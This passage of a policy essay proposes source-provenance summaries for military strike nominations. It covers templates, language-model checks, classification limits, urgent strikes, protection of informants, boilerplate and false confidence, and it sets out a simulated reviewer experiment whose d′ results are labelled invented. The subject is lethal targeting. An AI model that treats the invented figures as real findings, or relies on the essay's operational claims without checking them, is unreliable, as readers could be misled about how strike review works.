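| Language model | Can compare long reports and notice similar wording | May write fluent claims that the records do not support | Writes that phone data "confirm" staff at the workshop |

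Analysts could not write every summary in a fast campaign. If each took ten minutes, 1,000 nominations a day would require about 167 hours of work. Twenty people working ten hours each have 200 hours a day, so writing summaries would leave them little time for anything else.

A template is the most practical starting point, and NGA already uses one to label machine-generated products. The template should print "unknown" in any empty field, because treating a missing origin as proof that a source is independent would repeat the error the summary is supposed to expose.

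A language model could then look for problems that the template cannot detect. It might notice the same misspelt street name in two records, or find an article about a garage at Building 14's address. It should quote the words it relies on from each record so that ordinary software can check the quotations against the records. It should not write the final judgement without review, because a persuasive explanation can make readers more willing to accept a wrong answer.

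Another drawback of using a language model is that it can raise the summary's classification. If a model might reveal classified data it has been exposed to, ODNI requires its output to carry the highest classification of any of that data, unless established guidance justifies a different marking. If the model had processed the informant's top secret report, a reviewer with only a secret clearance might not be allowed to read its summary, even if the summary did not mention the informant.

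Analysts could concentrate on the nominations that the template or the model flagged. If a tenth of 1,000 daily nominations were flagged, spending ten minutes on each would take about 17 hours a day. However, a nomination might look fine because its records were incomplete, and nobody would then write a judgement for it. Reviewers should know when a summary came entirely from software, and commands should check a random sample of unflagged nominations.

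### Urgent strikes

Commanders may object that they have no time for source summaries. Harding (2026) reports in *AI at war in Iran* that the United States carried out 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days of the war, an average of 500 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had reduced processes that took hours or even days to seconds.

But if software saves hours, the military can spend one minute of them on reading. In the earlier example, 20 reviewers handling 500 nominations a day would each have eight minutes per nomination, and reading a 120-word summary would take one of those minutes. Filling in a template would take almost no staff time if the provenance record already existed.

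The case for a full summary is weaker when a missile launcher will leave in two minutes or soldiers are under fire. A shorter one could still help, such as "This was last identified as a launcher four minutes ago, by one source. Nobody has checked for civilians." If that is impossible, the commander should at least know that the source information is missing.

Directive 206's rule for urgent cases, which lets agencies add the sources up to 30 days later, would need three changes for strikes:

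- the reviewer gets the short version before the strike
- staff complete the full record soon afterwards, even if the strike seems to have gone well
- if the record shows a fault in a source, the command rechecks every pending nomination that relies on it

The last change matters most because a corrected record can prevent another mistaken strike. If the detector misclassified Building 14 as a workshop, it may have misclassified other buildings in the town the same way. A 30-day deadline would be far too long in a campaign with hundreds of strikes a day. A more sensible deadline would be 24 hours or the command's next use of the same source, whichever comes first.

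A full record would also help investigators. Airwars reviewed hundreds of US military assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not cover the technology used to choose the targets. After a strike on 2 February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a spokesperson told Airwars there was no indication that AI had been used in the targeting process. A stored source summary would let investigators check such a statement against the inputs.

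### Secret sources

Agencies may worry that a summary would expose their sources. If a summary said that an informant saw rocket parts inside Building 14 seven months ago, and few people had been inside, anyone who obtained it might work out who the informant was.

Most of the fields do not require that much detail. A reviewer would learn nearly as much from "a source with direct access, seven months ago, not vetted." Explicit rules can also improve secrecy. Eliot Jardines, who once led open-source efforts at ODNI, told Federal News Network that Standard 206-01 improves operational security because it makes clear when analysts should be completely explicit about a source and when they might not want to be.

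The second layer can also vary with the reader's clearance. In Directive 206, ODNI told the agencies to use digital credentials to customise each reader's access to cited material. Everyone could see the same summary, but only people with a top secret clearance could open the informant's report. The agencies' identifiers for reports are unclassified, so a reviewer without access could still give a cleared colleague the identifier and ask them to check the report.

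If a source is too sensitive to mention at all, someone with full access would have to complete the fields and pass on only the result. The reviewer would have to trust that person, so it would be safer to choose someone from outside the office that ran the source.

### Stock phrases

Any required text can become boilerplate. Staff could paste "sources are considered credible" into every summary, and a language model could reword it each time. ODNI already warns analysts against boilerplate when they explain how a judgement has changed.

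The best protection against vague summaries is to ask for facts that someone can check. An auditor can check whether a report is seven months old, but "recent reporting" can mean almost anything. Auditors could also test summaries by swapping those of two nominations. If the summary for Building 14 would be equally true of a bridge 50 kilometres away, it contains no useful information about either.

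Commands could shorten summaries by leaving out fields that contain nothing unusual. Directive 203 already lets recurring products, such as daily crisis reports, leave out confirmation that a judgement has not changed. But an empty field could mean that staff found no problem or that they did not look. The summary should therefore always distinguish between "searched, nothing found", "not searched" and "unknown".

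Staff could still fill in two of the fields with stock answers. They could list the same unsearched databases every day until nobody noticed them, and they could always write that "new evidence of civilian use" would reverse the nomination. Rules about wording cannot fully prevent this, so supervisors would have to send back summaries that lacked specifics.

### False confidence

The most serious objection is that a neat summary could make a bad nomination look as though someone had checked it. McMahon cites research in which many office workers relied too much on AI tools and accepted their output instead of using their own judgement. Reviewers could easily rely on a summary in the same way.

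One answer is to design the summary to show weaknesses. The Building 14 version opens with a seven-month-old observation and an unvetted informant, and it lists the steps nobody has taken. This would probably suit senior officials. Participants in the British exercise run by Hughes and colleagues saw AI results as useful for starting an investigation but insufficient on their own for high-stakes action.

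The design of a summary cannot help when the records are consistent but wrong. If an adversary had planted a false report and a matching database entry, the summary might truthfully describe two well-documented sources with no known link. The reviewer would then become more confident despite having less reason to be. A summary also could not correct a false database entry like the one on Minab, but only give someone a better chance of noticing it before the strike.

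### How to test it

A military could use a simulation to test whether the summary helps before requiring it. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* proposes a similar test of whether military users make better decisions when a map shows how uncertain its information is. The test uses a combat simulator and a case in which AI helps to recognise targets.

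Sixty trained reviewers could each judge 40 fictional nominations, 30 of them sound and 10 with a planted error. Each reviewer would see half of the nominations with a summary and half with only a label and a source count. Every nomination would appear in both forms, to different reviewers, so that one unusually easy case could not distort the result. This would give 300 decisions on faulty nominations with the summary and 300 without it.

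The planted errors should cover several kinds of failure:

- two records from one person
- an old observation under a recent edit date
- a withdrawn report that still supports the label
- a model used in conditions where it performs badly
- contrary evidence in a database that nobody searched
- false records that agree with one another

The last error is included to measure false confidence, because the summary would not reveal it. If reviewers approved more nominations with this error when they had a summary, the summary would be making them too trusting.

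The organisers should measure how many faulty nominations reviewers caught, how many sound ones they rejected and how long they took. Looking at the errors alone would be misleading, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch them all. A standard measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime") combines the two rates:

d′ = z(share of faulty nominations rejected) − z(share of sound nominations rejected)

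Here z converts a percentage into its position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means reviewers are better at telling faulty nominations from sound ones. A d′ of zero means they reject both equally often.

| Invented result | Faulty nominations rejected | Sound nominations rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the summary | 22% | 10% | 0.51 |
| With the summary, if it helps | 32% | 10% | 0.81 |
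| With the summary, if it only makes people suspicious | 32% | 16% | 0.53 |

In the last row, reviewers catch as many errors as in the row above, but mainly because they reject more nominations overall, including correct ones. A commander might still accept that result if a second look takes little time or effort and a mistaken strike would kill many people. But the military could achieve much the same result by telling reviewers to be stricter.

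Reviewers should work under a realistic time limit, such as 160 minutes for all 40 nominations, so that time spent on one summary leaves less for other cases, as it would in a war. The organisers could repeat the test with a limit of one minute per nomination to see whether the benefit disappears.

One weakness of the test is that a quarter of the nominations would be faulty, which is probably more than reviewers would expect in practice, so they might be unusually alert. Reviewers who had seen several summaries might also start asking about dates and copied sources when they had no summary. The organisers could check for this by having half the reviewers complete all their no-summary cases first. A further trial could separate the effect of the summary from that of its author by comparing summaries of the same nominations produced by an analyst, a template and a language model.
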